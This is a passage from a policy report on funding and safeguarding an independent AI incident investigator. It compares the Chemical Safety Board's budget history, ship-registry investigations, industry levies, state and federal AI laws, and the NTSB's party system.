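| 2021 | Closing the board | $12.0m | $14.3m |
| 2022 | Keeping it | $13.4m | $14.7m |
| 2023 | Keeping it | $14.4m | $15.2m |
| 2024 | Keeping it | $14.4m | $14.8m |
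| 2025 | Keeping it | $14.4m | $14.4m |
| 2026 | Closing the board | $14.0m | $13.6m |

Congress raised the board's budget by 27% in cash terms between FY 2018 and FY 2026, but prices rose at least as much. In FY 2010 the board had about $11.1 million, or around $16.5 million in 2025 prices, so its budget is now smaller in real terms.

The White House has probably influenced these amounts even though it lost every vote. When the president requests no money for the board, its supporters in Congress work to restore the previous year's amount, and few argue for more. The final figure for FY 2026 was $400,000 below the year before, yet by June 2026 the board's supporters were describing it as full funding.

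### FY 2026, FY 2027 and the Longview disaster

In both of the latest rounds the House began with a deep cut.

| Fiscal year | White House | House committee | Senate committee | Enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $0 | $8.2m | $14.4m | $14.0m |
| 2027 | $0 | $8.2m at first, then $14.0m | Published its bill on 12 November 2026 | Still undecided in mid-November 2026 |

The CSB usually spends about $290,000 per employee, so $8.2 million would pay for 28 people. It had about 30 in 2022, when it was struggling with its backlog.

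The Senate kept the board funded for FY 2026. Its appropriations committee approved $14.4 million by 26 votes to 2, according to Safety+Health's *Senate committee advances bill that would preserve Chemical Safety Board funding*. The compromise of $14 million then passed the House by 397 to 28 and the Senate by 82 to 15. These majorities are weak evidence of how members view the CSB, since they were voting on three large spending bills at once. Very few of them have ever voted on the board alone.

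The FY 2027 round started the same way. The House subcommittee's bill of 20 May 2026 included about $8 million for the board, according to House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *Interior, Environment, and Related Agencies*. Six days later, a tank of caustic liquid used in making paper ruptured at the Nippon Dynawave mill in Longview, Washington, and killed 11 workers. CSB investigators arrived the next day.

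The district's representative, Marie Gluesenkamp Perez, a Democrat, sits on the House Appropriations Committee, which was due to consider the bill on 3 June. The committee adopted her amendment adding more than $5 million, according to her office's *Gluesenkamp Perez Secures Full Funding for Federal Agency Investigating Mill Incident* (2026). Dake reported that the amendment had support from both parties (*Longview implosion prompts Rep. Gluesenkamp Perez to fight*, 2026). Gluesenkamp Perez thought it helped that the subcommittee's Republican chair, Mike Simpson, came from Idaho, another timber state.

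The Longview disaster changed the House bill within eight days. It may not have changed the amount the board will eventually get, because the Senate had undone an almost identical cut the year before. The House Appropriations Committee approved the whole Interior bill by 35 to 27, according to its *Committee Approves FY27 Interior and Environment Appropriations Act* (2026). The equivalent vote in 2025 was 33 to 28, so the disaster had no obvious effect on the wider argument over spending.

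The board was also lucky. If the tank had failed two weeks later, or in a district whose representative was not on the committee, the cut would probably have gone to the Senate. An AI investigator could rely even less on such luck. The people harmed by an AI agent that breaks into computer systems may be scattered across several countries, with no member of Congress who represents them as Gluesenkamp Perez represents Longview.

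In July she wrote to the Senate's appropriators asking them to match the House. The new fiscal year began before they had published anything. Over the summer, each chamber had passed a stopgap to keep agencies at FY 2026 levels, the House's until 4 December and the Senate's until 11 December, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Interior, Environment, and Related Agencies* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released the text of its Interior bill on 12 November, six weeks into the fiscal year the bill covers.

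### The case for closing the board

The administration's main argument for eliminating the CSB is that it duplicates other agencies' work. An OMB spokesperson told Oregon Public Broadcasting that the board "is redundant and duplicates authorities properly vested in EPA and OSHA" (Sherwood, 2026, *Trump budget would eliminate agency investigating Longview chemical disaster*). In its FY 2026 budget, the White House also argued that the board produces "unprompted studies" of the chemical industry and recommends policies that it has no power to create or enforce. It wanted agencies that can write rules to do that work instead.

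This criticism has some merit. After a serious explosion, a plant operator may have to give the same account to OSHA, the EPA and the CSB. The board's recommendations can also be naive, because it never has to write or defend a regulation. The first Trump administration made a milder version of the criticism in 2017. It conceded that some of the board's investigations were excellent, but complained of friction with other agencies and of a leadership too keen on new regulation.

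The three bodies look for different things, though. OSHA enforces workplace safety rules and has six months to issue a citation, and the EPA enforces rules on preventing and reporting releases. The CSB can investigate causes that no rule covers. Jordan Barab, a former deputy head of OSHA, made this argument in Maui News' *Trump administration wants to close the watchdog investigating West Virginia's chemical disasters*, citing fatigue, poor maintenance and changes of management as examples. Barab admires the CSB, but he also helped run one of the agencies said to duplicate its work.

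In 2002 the board published a study of 167 serious accidents involving chemicals that react dangerously with each other or with heat. More than half involved chemicals that the main OSHA and EPA safety rules for chemical plants did not cover. An inspector checking compliance could have visited many of those plants and found no violations.

That study was unprompted, in OMB's sense, and so was one on combustible dust. In 2006 the CSB reported that 281 dust fires and explosions had killed 119 workers over 25 years, and it urged OSHA to write a rule. Fifteen months later, sugar dust exploded at the Imperial Sugar refinery in Georgia and killed 14 people. An investigator that could act only when prompted would have had to wait for that explosion before studying the hazard. But the case also supports the White House's other complaint, because OSHA never issued the rule. It dropped the project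 in 2017, and the board could only object.

In the years when the CSB had no money, the EPA and OSHA investigated accidents jointly instead. After an explosion killed five workers at the Napp Technologies plant in Lodi, New Jersey, in April 1995, the two agencies took until October 1997 to publish their report. That was two and a half years, no faster than the CSB's investigations. Congress funded the separate board that same autumn, which suggests that it was not impressed by the joint arrangement.

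The president's budget also doesn't give the regulators the means to take over the CSB's work. In its FY 2027 request, the White House proposed closing the CSB on the grounds that it duplicates the EPA's work, while cutting the EPA's own budget from $8.8 billion to $4.2 billion.

#### What auditors found

Government auditors have often criticised the CSB, but their criticisms mostly suggest that duplication is not the problem. In 2008 the Government Accountability Office criticised the board for failing to investigate many accidents that the law required it to investigate. In 2013 the EPA's inspector general reported that the board was taking too long to finish cases and lacked an effective system for managing them. Both problems were real, and the second had a good deal to do with the board's leadership as well as its budget. These audits might reasonably lead a legislature to demand new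 management, but they give it little reason to conclude that too many people were investigating chemical accidents.

#### Saving money and obeying the president

Fiscal restraint is a legitimate argument for closing the CSB, but closing it would save very little, because the agency gets only about one dollar in every 3,000 in the Interior bill. In the House, Simpson defended his FY 2027 bill by saying that cuts elsewhere were needed to give more money to Native American tribes, wildland firefighters and energy production, according to notes of the session in Kountoupes Denham Carr & Reid's *House Appropriations Full Committee Markup* (2026). Every appropriator has to make choices like this. But his office didn't answer a newspaper's questions about why so small an agency faced so deep a cut, according to Chemical Processing's *Congress Considers Drastic Budget Cuts to Chemical Safety Board*.

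The board's chair, Steve Owens, argued in a film the board released in June 2025 that the agency pays for itself if it has prevented even one catastrophe. The administration had by then again proposed closing it. Nobody can prove that a report prevented an explosion, but the claim is plausible because a catastrophe can cost far more than the board does. BP set aside $1.6 billion to compensate the victims of the Texas City explosion, enough to run the CSB for more than a century.

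OMB has recently added a constitutional objection, calling the CSB "an unconstitutional independent agency" because the president can't oversee it as he sees fit. The Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* a few weeks later strengthened this objection, but it applies to the members' protection from dismissal and isn't a reason to close the board.

### What a failed threat costs

Congress has refused every proposal to close the CSB that it has voted on, but in 2018 the EPA's inspector general warned that the repeated proposals were making it harder for the board to attract, hire and keep staff. An experienced process safety engineer can work for a refinery or a consultancy instead of an agency that the president wants to shut within the year. Some will still choose the agency, but the board would be unwise to rely on recruiting only such people.

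In 2025, before Congress had voted, the White House told the board to start planning its own closure. Such planning takes up the time of managers, lawyers and personnel staff who would otherwise be hiring investigators and getting reports out. One of the three remaining members, Catherine Sandoval, resigned that July and returned to her university. By December the board had fewer than 50 employees, compared with the 58 it had wanted for FY 2025. The threats can't explain the whole shortfall, because Congress had never funded 58 positions.

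Annual budgets make long investigations hard to plan. The president signed the FY 2026 appropriation on 23 January 2026, so the board didn't know its budget for nearly four months of the fiscal year, and for six weeks it had none. It then knew its budget for about eight months, only four of which remained when the Longview tank failed in May. CSB investigations usually take between six and 18 months, according to Sherwood, so the board had to open its most important case in years without knowing whether it could pay to finish it.

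By late August, investigators had established that an inspection contractor had judged the tank "not fit for continued service" ten months before it failed, according to OPB's *Longview chemical tank was called unfit for service before deadly failure* (2026). They next have to find out who read that judgment, what those people decided and why. This is the slow part of an investigation, and closing the board would cut it off. The threat of closure may also make investigations smaller from the start, since a manager who might have to shut the office in September has good reason not to commission a year of metallurgical tests in June.

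Even a fully funded board can stop working if it has no members. The terms of the Chemical Safety Board's last two members end in February 2027, and Congress can't appoint their successors through a budget vote.

### Who defends the board

The CSB's defenders disagree about most other things. The United Steelworkers, whose members work in refineries and chemical plants, want it kept, and so do environmental groups in the towns around the plants. Gluesenkamp Perez, a Democrat, supports the board, and Shelley Moore Capito, a Republican senator from West Virginia, has long supported it too, according to her spokesperson. Her state has an interest in the board's work, since the CSB has opened eight investigations there since 2008 and a chemical leak at the Ames Goldsmith plant killed two workers in April 2026.

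Even the American Chemistry Council, the trade association for the big chemical manufacturers that the board investigates, has backed keeping the board.

Chemical companies have several reasons to want the board. A plant manager in Texas can learn from an explosion in Ohio only if somebody publishes the details, and the Ohio company's lawyers will advise against it. The board publishes them, often with an animated film of the accident that companies use to train staff. Its reports also carry little legal risk for the companies. And a careful company suffers for a careless one, because neighbours, insurers and legislators tend to judge the whole industry by its worst plant. A credible outside report can at least show that the worst plant had problems the others don't.

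A designer should be slightly wary of this support. An industry might endorse its investigator because the reports are useful or because they are too weak to threaten it, and the endorsement alone doesn't show which. There is some good evidence that the CSB's reports aren't weak, starting with what it wrote about BP. But if only the companies had supported the board, Congress would have been right to question their reasons.

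It's uncertain whether frontier developers would defend an AI investigator in the same way. They too suffer when a competitor's model does something alarming, and their methods are similar enough that they could learn from each other's failures. But they are few, they guard their methods closely, and a company's rivals would be the first to read a published account of how it trains its agents. The hospitals, banks and software companies that use the models may be better allies. They bear much of the damage, they can't see inside the models, and there are many more of them, in every congressional district.

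### Voting the money further ahead

Even so, annual appropriation has kept chemical companies from threatening the CSB's budget and presidents from closing it alone, either of which would have been worse. Elected members of Congress decided in public that the country should have a chemical accident investigator, and voters can remove them for it. An investigator with a permanently guaranteed income would be safer, but it could also stay slow or badly run, as the CSB was in the early 2010s, with no one able to make it improve.

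An annual budget guarantees money for only one year, but a major AI investigation may take 12 to 18 months. The simplest fix is for the legislature to keep voting every year but set each budget a year earlier, so that in 2027 it decides the budget for FY 2029. The investigator would then always know its income for at least the coming year, and would have time to finish its open cases if the legislature cut its funding.

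Congress already votes some money a year in advance in the bill that funds the CSB. In the FY 2026 act, it gave the Indian Health Service $5.3 billion to spend in FY 2027, so that clinics could stay open if the next budget was late. Doing the same for the CSB would take $14 million. Britain gets a similar effect by setting departments' budgets for several years at a time, though a minister can still move money away from an investigator inside the department.

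Money voted in advance is safer than an annual budget, but Congress can still take it back. The Corporation for Public Broadcasting, which supported American public radio and television, used to get its money two years ahead to shield it from political pressure. In July 2025 Congress cancelled $1.1 billion that it had already voted, and the corporation shut down. Cancelling the money took a majority in both chambers and a public fight, though, while an annual budget can lapse if Congress does nothing.

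A bill for an AI investigator should pair the advance vote with two smaller protections. The money should stay available for at least three years, which would make it much harder for a White House to withhold it until it expires. If Congress misses its deadline, the investigator's funding should automatically continue at the previous year's level, adjusted for inflation, until Congress votes to change it or to close the investigator.

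## Charging the industry that is investigated

Congress can take back even money it approved two years earlier. The obvious alternative is to charge the frontier developers, whose models cause the incidents and who can easily afford to fund a small investigator. But there are several ways to charge them, and some would make the investigator less independent than an annual vote in Congress does.

### Four ways to make companies pay

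A levy is a compulsory charge on an industry to fund a public body. The government sets the total, and a formula divides it among the companies. A fee per investigation falls only on the company that had the accident. Some bodies, including many ship registers, keep the registration fees that companies pay them. A law can also require each company to hire and pay an auditor of its choice.

| Arrangement | Who can cut the money | Who could be punished through it |
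|---|---|---|
| Levy set by formula | Whoever approves the total | The investigator, if its reports annoy the approver |
| Fee per investigation | The company, by disputing the bill or not reporting | Companies that report incidents |
| Registration fee kept by the body | Companies, by registering elsewhere | The investigator, if its reports annoy its customers |
| Auditor of the company's choice | The company, by hiring someone else next time | The auditor |

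Only the levy is out of the individual company's hands. Its weakness is that somebody in government usually still has to approve the total.

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, charges something close to a fee per investigation. Since 2012 it has billed businesses by the hour when its inspectors find a material breach of the law. A government-commissioned review warned in 2014 that tying the regulator's income to its findings could damage its reputation for impartiality.

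Such a fee would be even more awkward for a no-blame investigator. To charge only the companies at fault, it would have to decide who was at fault. If it charged everyone involved, a hospital that had been hacked could be billed for the investigation. The investigator would also earn the most from long investigations of rich companies, and people would notice that incentive.

### Ship registers that investigate their own customers

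Every merchant ship has a flag state, the country where it is registered and whose law applies aboard. Some countries accept only ships with a connection to them, such as a local owner, while others run open registers that also take foreign-owned ships. The International Chamber of Shipping (2025), a shipowners' association, lists Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands among the six largest open registers. An owner who dislikes one register can move the ship to another, so the registers compete for customers.

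Private companies run two of these registers from Virginia. International Registries, Inc. runs the Marshall Islands' register, and LISCR runs Liberia's. Shipowners' fees fund both companies, which share the revenue with the two countries.

The same companies also investigate accidents. The Marshall Islands' maritime administrator is formally responsible for investigations, but employees of International Registries, Inc. do the work. The company's *Investigations* (2023) describes how staff in Reston, Virginia, and Long Beach, California, assess each reported accident and decide how far to investigate. Owners of Liberian-flagged ships report accidents to a government official, and the registry investigates when this may help to show whether the rules should change, according to the Liberian Registry's *Marine Investigations*. In both cases, a business decides how thoroughly to investigate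 customers who can move their ships to another registry.

#### What the international code requires

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations' shipping agency, has had a mandatory Casualty Investigation Code since 2010. Flag states must investigate every "very serious marine casualty" (the total loss of a ship, a death or severe damage to the environment) and send the report to the IMO. The investigators must be impartial and able to report without interference from anyone the outcome may affect. But the code doesn't specify who should pay for the investigations, and it sets no mandatory time frame, as marine insurers complain in IUMI's *Casualty Investigations* (2026).

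Flag states have often ignored the code. Bakhsh found no report for 47% of almost 900 very serious casualties over five years (*Flag states fail to file serious casualty reports*). Lloyd's List's *Flag states still failing to submit casualty reports* later put the share without a published report at nearly 40%, and many of the existing reports missed basic standards.

Another article, *Paying lip service to casualty investigations is risking lives* in Lloyd's List, partly blames the registers' commercial position for poor investigations. Its sources inside the system thought that many governments either did the minimum or were beholden to the lawyers of companies they "can ill afford to lose as customers". It also cites a study by an oil companies' marine forum, which found that reports on serious casualties rarely got beyond the immediate physical causes. The CSB's Texas City report did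 go further, and was much more useful as a result.

Critics often cite two cases from the Marshall Islands' record. The ore carrier Stellar Daisy sank in the South Atlantic in March 2017 with the loss of 22 lives, and the report came out just over two years later, according to the shipping magazine IBJ. The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, which exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010 and killed 11 workers, also flew the Marshall Islands flag. The US Coast Guard concluded that the flag state had "effectively abdicated" its duty to inspect the rig, according to Winston & Strawn's *Coast Guard Deepwater Horizon Report Questions Open Ship Registries*. In reply, the Marshall Islands questioned whether the Coast Guard's report was complete.

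#### Are the private registers worse?

The figures for individual flags don't show that private registers are worse. The *Bulk Carrier Casualty Report 2025* (2025) from Intercargo, an association of dry cargo shipowners, covers 20 lost ships.

| Flag | Ships lost | Reports available | Average months to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marshall Islands | 2 | 2 | 23 |
| Liberia | 1 | 1 | 33 |
| Panama | 7 | 4 | 14.5 |
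| Australia | 1 | 1 | 37 |
| Hong Kong | 1 | 1 | 44 |
| China | 2 | 0 | – |
| All 20 losses | 20 | 13 | 25.5 |

Both privately run registers had reported on all their losses. China, whose government runs its register, had reported on neither of its two, and Australia, which has a well-regarded public investigator, took more than three years over its only case. Panama has long included a charge for accident investigation in shipowners' annual bills, so it can't easily blame a lack of funds for its three missing reports. Twenty ships are too few for a ranking, but they suggest that a body funded by its customers' fees can finish its reports if it wants to. It matters more whether those reports are as blunt as an independent body's would be, but that is harder to measure.

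Investigation reports have recently become faster and now cover more accidents, according to IUMI's *Casualty investigations* (2025). But Lloyd's List reported that flag states had blocked a mandatory 12-month deadline for reports. The better flag states reasonably argued that complex cases take time, but worse ones could use the same argument to excuse their own delays. The IMO has since begun a full review of the code to make reports faster and better, according to Bureau Veritas, a company that certifies ships.

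An AI company can move more easily than a refinery. If a small country offered a lenient register for AI companies and let its investigator keep the fees, it would soon have the same problem as the shipping registers. The charge should depend on where a company sells or runs its models, so that the company can't avoid it by changing its registered address.

### Why railways leave the bill to taxpayers

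A railway can't avoid a fee by registering in another country, as a ship can, so a rail investigator could charge the industry without driving business abroad. Britain, Australia and Spain still pay for their rail investigators wholly or mainly out of taxes.

These governments do collect money from railways. Britain's Office of Rail and Road, which regulates rail safety, charges companies a safety levy based on their turnover from railway work. Australia's national rail safety regulator also charges operators.

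One reason for treating the investigator differently is that much of a levy would be public money anyway. The British state owns Network Rail, which runs most of the track, and Spain owns both Adif and Renfe, so a levy on them would move taxpayers' money from one public body to another. Another reason is that the RAIB costs only about £5 million a year, which hardly justifies a new charge and the staff to collect it. Finally, a report that clears the track company will convince fewer people if the track company paid for it.

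Frontier developers are private companies with large revenues, so charging them would bring in new money. The investigator could still appear beholden to the companies that fund it, but setting the charge by formula largely solves this problem, because what a company owes would not depend on the report's conclusions.

### Whether a levy keeps politics out

Supporters of levies cite several American financial bodies that get their money outside the yearly appropriation. But politicians have cut the funding of at least three of them, each time through whoever approves or requests the money.

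The Office of Financial Research (OFR) most resembles an accident investigator, because it mainly studies dangers to the financial system and publishes what it finds. Congress created it after the 2008 financial crisis and made the largest banks pay for it. But the office is part of the Treasury, and its director has to consult the Treasury secretary on its budget. During the first Trump administration, its FY 2018 budget fell by about a quarter, to roughly $76 million, and it planned to cut more than a third of its staff. The budget cut saved taxpayers little money, because the banks were paying for the office.

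The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit listed companies. Congress set it up in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed and its auditor turned out to have approved misleading accounts. Listed companies and brokers pay most of the board's costs, in rough proportion to their size, so the accounting firms it inspects provide little of its income. However, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator, has to approve the board's budget every year. For 2026 it approved about $362 million, 9% less than the year before.

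The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) looked the safest of the three. Strictly speaking, it has no levy. Its director asks the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, for the money the bureau needs, up to a limit set by law. The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in 2024.

But a director can also request no money. Mick Mulvaney did so for one quarter in 2018, and Russell Vought, who also heads the Office of Management and Budget, did so in February 2025 while trying to shut down most of the bureau's work. That July, Congress cut the limit on what the bureau can draw from the Federal Reserve from 12% to 6.5% of the Fed's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for inflation. Vought requested $145 million in January 2026, after a judge rejected the administration's argument that the bureau could no longer lawfully draw money.

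Levies still have advantages. A body with its own income can keep working when Congress misses a budget deadline, and a president can't plausibly claim that closing it would save taxpayers much. But a levy only changes who has to agree to the budget. If that person is a minister, or a director the president can dismiss, the investigator may be worse off than with an annual appropriation. Congress has repeatedly refused to close the CSB, whereas Mulvaney could request zero funding without a vote.

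The statute should therefore fix the amount, raise it with inflation and have the tax authority transfer it to the investigator each year without anyone having to request or approve it. It should also contain a standing appropriation, because a US agency can't spend even the money it collects without authority from Congress. Congress could still cut the amount, but only by passing a law.

### What New York and Illinois charge

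New York has chosen to fund its AI office with a levy. The RAISE Act creates the office within the state's Department of Financial Services to receive incident reports and enforce the law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The office is a regulator rather than an investigator, but a drafter can still borrow from its funding rules.

Section 1428, *Large frontier developer disclosure* (New York State Senate, 2026), requires the department to assess large frontier developers "in pro rata shares" for all the direct and indirect costs of administering the act. Once the act takes effect, no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share. A developer could avoid the charge only by keeping its frontier models out of New York, whereas a shipowner can change flags and carry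 on trading.

The section doesn't contain a formula. "Pro rata" means in proportion, but the department could reasonably base the charge on revenue, the number of models or something else. Until it chooses, a company with a large bill may suspect that the department is punishing it. That suspicion is a nuisance for a regulator, but it would be worse for an investigator because the company could use it to discredit a report. The formula should therefore be in the statute.

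New York's levy also doesn't free the office from annual politics. The state constitution requires an appropriation before the state spends money from any of its funds, so the legislature and the governor still have a say in how much the office can spend, even though the developers pay for it.

A version of the Illinois General Assembly's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, includes a similar charge. The state's emergency management agency would estimate the cost of running the law for the year and charge each large developer its pro rata share. It would also charge for any deficit from earlier years. An investigator could use the same deficit rule, because one bad incident can push costs above even a careful estimate, but it would need a reserve to pay its staff until it collected the next charge.

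### When the company hires its own auditor

Illinois also makes developers pay for annual independent audits beginning in 2028, separately from the state's charge. The auditor checks the developer's compliance with the law and assesses its internal controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The developer picks the auditor and negotiates the price.

The law bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and payment can't depend on the result, as Morrison Foerster notes. But the developer can hire a different auditor the next year, so an auditor who wants to keep the client has a reason to be lenient. Under the bill's text, the developer may also stop the auditor from taking notes or removing documents, and the developer sends the state a redacted copy of the audit report.

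There is good evidence that this arrangement can corrupt audits. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment with 473 factories there, published in 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan randomly assigned auditors to some of the factories, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other engineers check some of the readings. In the second year they also paid auditors for accuracy. Under the old system, auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. Auditors in the new system falsely reported compliance about 80% less often, and the factories they audited polluted less.

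The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the payments. Measuring smoke is also easier than judging an AI company's controls. That probably makes the problem worse for AI, because a lenient judgment is harder to catch than a false reading.

#### The federal bill

The federal *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would go further than Illinois. It would also require large developers to hire and pay an annual auditor, and the very largest to retain an "independent verification organization" (IVO), a body licensed by the Commerce Department that judges whether a developer's safety measures are good enough. The IVO requirement would apply to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over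 the previous three years.

These verifiers would be more independent than the Illinois auditors. They would report at least every six months and send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't tone it down first. They would have to disclose their funding sources, and the department could revoke the licence of any verifier that lost its independence from the AI industry. The Government Accountability Office would report to Congress every year on how independent the verifiers were.

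The developer would still choose which licensed verifier to use. The bill doesn't specify who pays, but a company normally pays the firm it retains. After a critical safety incident, the department could require the developer to obtain an extra assessment. This is the closest the bill comes to an accident investigation, and the developer could be the one hiring the investigators, who might also have approved the safety measures that failed.

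The FRONTIER Act would leave the government short of money to supervise any of this. It authorises no appropriation, and its only fee covers the cost of running the register of developers. An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, authorised $100 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2029 and gave the government wider powers to charge fees, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, published on the forum LessWrong.

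J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen had worried about federal staffing even in the earlier draft. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) quotes him as saying that without federal workers to enforce it, "it's just words on paper". The tech industry group NetChoice complained instead that the audits could put companies' trade secrets at risk. The FRONTIER Act was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*.

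Private verifiers can be useful for routine checks, since they can hire quickly and pay market salaries. Congress could make them more trustworthy by copying Gujarat's system, in which the department would assign a verifier to each developer and pay the verifiers from a common pool of fees. After a serious incident, though, a verifier's work should be part of the evidence, and somebody the developer didn't hire should investigate.

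### Dividing the bill among developers

The basic AI investigator costed earlier needs about $24 million a year. Suppose that the companies subject to the levy have a combined revenue of $100 billion:

*levy rate = annual budget ÷ combined revenue = $24 million ÷ $100 billion = 0.024%*

That comes to $24 for every $100,000 of revenue. A developer with $500 million in revenue, the level above which Illinois counts a developer as large, would pay $120,000 a year. Even the more realistic budget of $38 million would require a rate of only 0.038%. Cost is therefore a weak argument against the levy. The drafter should worry more about how to divide it among companies, because they will try to reduce whatever the formula counts.

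The three developers in this example are invented. Each row at the bottom divides the same $24 million in a different way.

| | Developer A | Developer B | Developer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $60bn | $30bn | $10bn |
| Share of training compute | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Incidents reported | 12 | 2 | 10 |
| Charge by revenue | $14.4m | $7.2m | $2.4m |
| Charge by training compute | $9.6m | $9.6m | $4.8m |
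| Charge by incidents | $12m | $2m | $10m |

#### Charging by incident

Charging by the number of incidents gives companies a reason not to report them, and the investigator learns of many incidents only through those reports. The charge seems fair in that the companies that cause the most work pay the most. But if Developer C kept quiet about five of its ten incidents, its bill would fall from $10 million to about $6.3 million. Because the budget would stay the same, Developer A would pay about $3.2 million more and Developer B about $500,000 more, although neither had done anything wrong.

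Hiding a single incident would save Developer C about $610,000. The Illinois bill caps the fine for a first failure to report at $1 million. Even if the fine were always the maximum, the company would expect to save money by hiding the incident whenever it thought its chance of getting caught was below about 61%. For an incident inside its own computers, the chance is probably much lower than that.

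If companies were charged for each incident they reported, near misses would be the first to go unreported, because they leave no victims to complain. OpenAI took 83 days to tell Services Australia about a breach that did little harm, even though it faced no charge for reporting it. Charging only for incidents that the investigator decides to take up would have a similar effect. The investigator would also have to wonder whether companies saw each new case as a fine.

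#### Charging by training compute

A levy could be based on training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. American laws already use training compute to define frontier models, with a threshold of 10^26 operations in Illinois, and it is somewhat related to a model's capability. The levy would also apply to a company that trains a powerful model and gives it away.

However, training methods keep getting more efficient, so a company could build an equally dangerous model with less compute and pay less. The investigator would also have to rely on companies' own compute figures or spend time checking them, whereas revenue appears in audited accounts.

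A levy could also be based on what companies spend on AI development, which the FRONTIER Act also uses to sort them. But the Act's definition includes spending on security and evaluation, so the levy would tax companies for testing their models.

#### Charging by revenue

Revenue is the best of these, mainly because a company will rarely turn away customers to avoid a 0.024% levy. But Google's parent company earns most of its money from advertising, so a levy on total revenue would make it pay much of the bill for reasons unrelated to AI. A levy on AI revenue alone would be fairer, but it would start disputes over how much search advertising revenue counts as AI revenue. A company that gives its models away might also have almost no AI revenue.

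The law could charge developers based on their AI revenue, require an auditor to certify that revenue, and set a minimum payment for any developer above a certain level of training compute. The minimum could be a few hundred thousand dollars, enough to make developers of free models contribute without driving out smaller developers.

There would still be very few payers. The PCAOB can collect from thousands of companies, but in the example Developer A alone provides 60% of the money. If Developer A challenged its bill in court during an investigation, the investigator could run short of cash within months. The tax authority should therefore collect the levy a year in advance, based on the previous year's revenue, and the Treasury should cover any late payment and recover it from the company. The investigator shouldn't learn who has paid, and a developer's bill should follow the formula whether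 or not it is under investigation.

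## Using company experts without depending on them

Even an investigator that takes no money directly from a company will usually need help from the company's engineers, because the people who built or run a failed system tend to understand it best. Without their help, the investigator may misread the evidence. But the engineers work for a company that the report may embarrass, so an investigator that relies on them may learn only what the company wants it to know.

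The American NTSB brings company experts into its investigations and controls what they do there, while Britain's RAIB and MAIB use their own inspectors and ask the company to comment near the end.

### How the party system works

Under the NTSB's party system, companies and other organisations involved in an accident supply experts, who work under the board's direction. NTSB's *The Party System* describes this as a way to make the board's resources go further.

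After a major accident, the NTSB's investigator in charge chooses the parties to the investigation. The Code of Federal Regulations (2021) limits them to organisations whose people, activities or products were involved and which can supply suitable technical staff. The usual parties include operators, manufacturers, unions and emergency services (NTSB, 2024). In an air crash investigation, only the FAA has a right to be a party.

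A party can't send a lawyer, an insurer or anyone who represents people claiming compensation. The board also turns away most executives who have no technical knowledge. Where possible, the company shouldn't send anyone who was directly involved in the accident.

Each representative signs the NTSB's *Certification of Party Representative*, which forbids them to withhold relevant information. They also certify that they are taking part to help the safety investigation, not to prepare for litigation. Each party names a coordinator with enough authority to answer most requests without asking head office.

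The investigator in charge then divides the work among groups, such as operations and weather. An NTSB investigator chairs each group, and only parties with relevant expertise can join. The members examine the evidence together and write joint notes, which they all sign, adding any objections in writing. The chair later turns the notes into a factual report and sends the members a draft, but doesn't need their agreement to the final version.

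The company's experts leave once the group has established the facts. NTSB staff analyse the facts without them, and the board members decide the probable cause. The parties can still propose findings, a cause and recommendations in writing, and the board expects them to send copies to the other parties.

In the meantime, a party may not publish what it has learned. It may tell colleagues who need the information to fix a safety problem, but it must inform the investigator in charge before making the fix. If it reviews its own procedures because of the accident, it must give the board its findings. An investigator of AI incidents should copy this last rule, because developers often write internal reviews after an incident.

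Norman Mineta, a former chair of the House aviation subcommittee, defended the party system in Salon's *Crash course in ethics* (1999), arguing that the parties' biases cancel out. The airline would like to blame the aircraft and the manufacturer would like to blame the pilots, but each has experts who can spot the other's evasions. But Doug Herlihy, a former NTSB investigator, answered "All the time" when asked whether party members had ever delayed, shaded or misled.

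#### Punishing a party

The NTSB can suspend or expel a party that withholds information or disobeys instructions. This threat is weakened because the board invited the party for expertise the board lacks, and would lose access to it by removing the party.

In March 2018, a Tesla using the company's Autopilot driver-assistance system hit a highway barrier in Mountain View, California, and the driver died. The NTSB needed Tesla's help to decode the car's data, but it removed the company as a party to the investigation in April after Tesla published its own account of the crash, which pointed to the driver's inattention. Tesla said it had already withdrawn. The board finished the investigation without Tesla and in 2020 criticised both the driver's reliance on Autopilot and how the system checked that drivers were paying attention.

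The board chose a milder punishment than expulsion for Boeing after the Alaska Airlines door plug blew out in January 2024. Investigators were examining the aircraft within 22 hours, according to Featherston and Sterman's *Fly By*, but two months later the board was still asking Boeing who had worked on the plug at the factory. That June, a Boeing executive discussed the case with journalists. In response, the board stopped giving Boeing information from the investigation, but let it remain a party and still required it to provide evidence. This approach suits AI better than expulsion because the developer loses information it values and the investigator keeps its source of evidence.

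### The British alternative

RAIB and MAIB inspectors themselves do most of the work that the NTSB shares with parties. Many used to work on the railways or at sea, so they can read a signalling diagram or a ship's stability calculations without help. They still need companies for records, test equipment and explanations. The RAIB also trains some railway employees to record evidence that might disappear before its inspectors arrive.

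The company's main chance to influence the report comes when it receives a confidential draft. If the report might harm someone's reputation, the MAIB gives them about a month to respond to the draft, and disclosing it without permission is an offence.

The British method gives a company fewer chances to steer an investigation. But if the inspectors misunderstand a system in the first week, they may not find out until the draft goes out a year later. The method also works only if the investigator employs enough people who understand the technology. An AI investigator with about five such specialists would probably need something closer to the American system at first.

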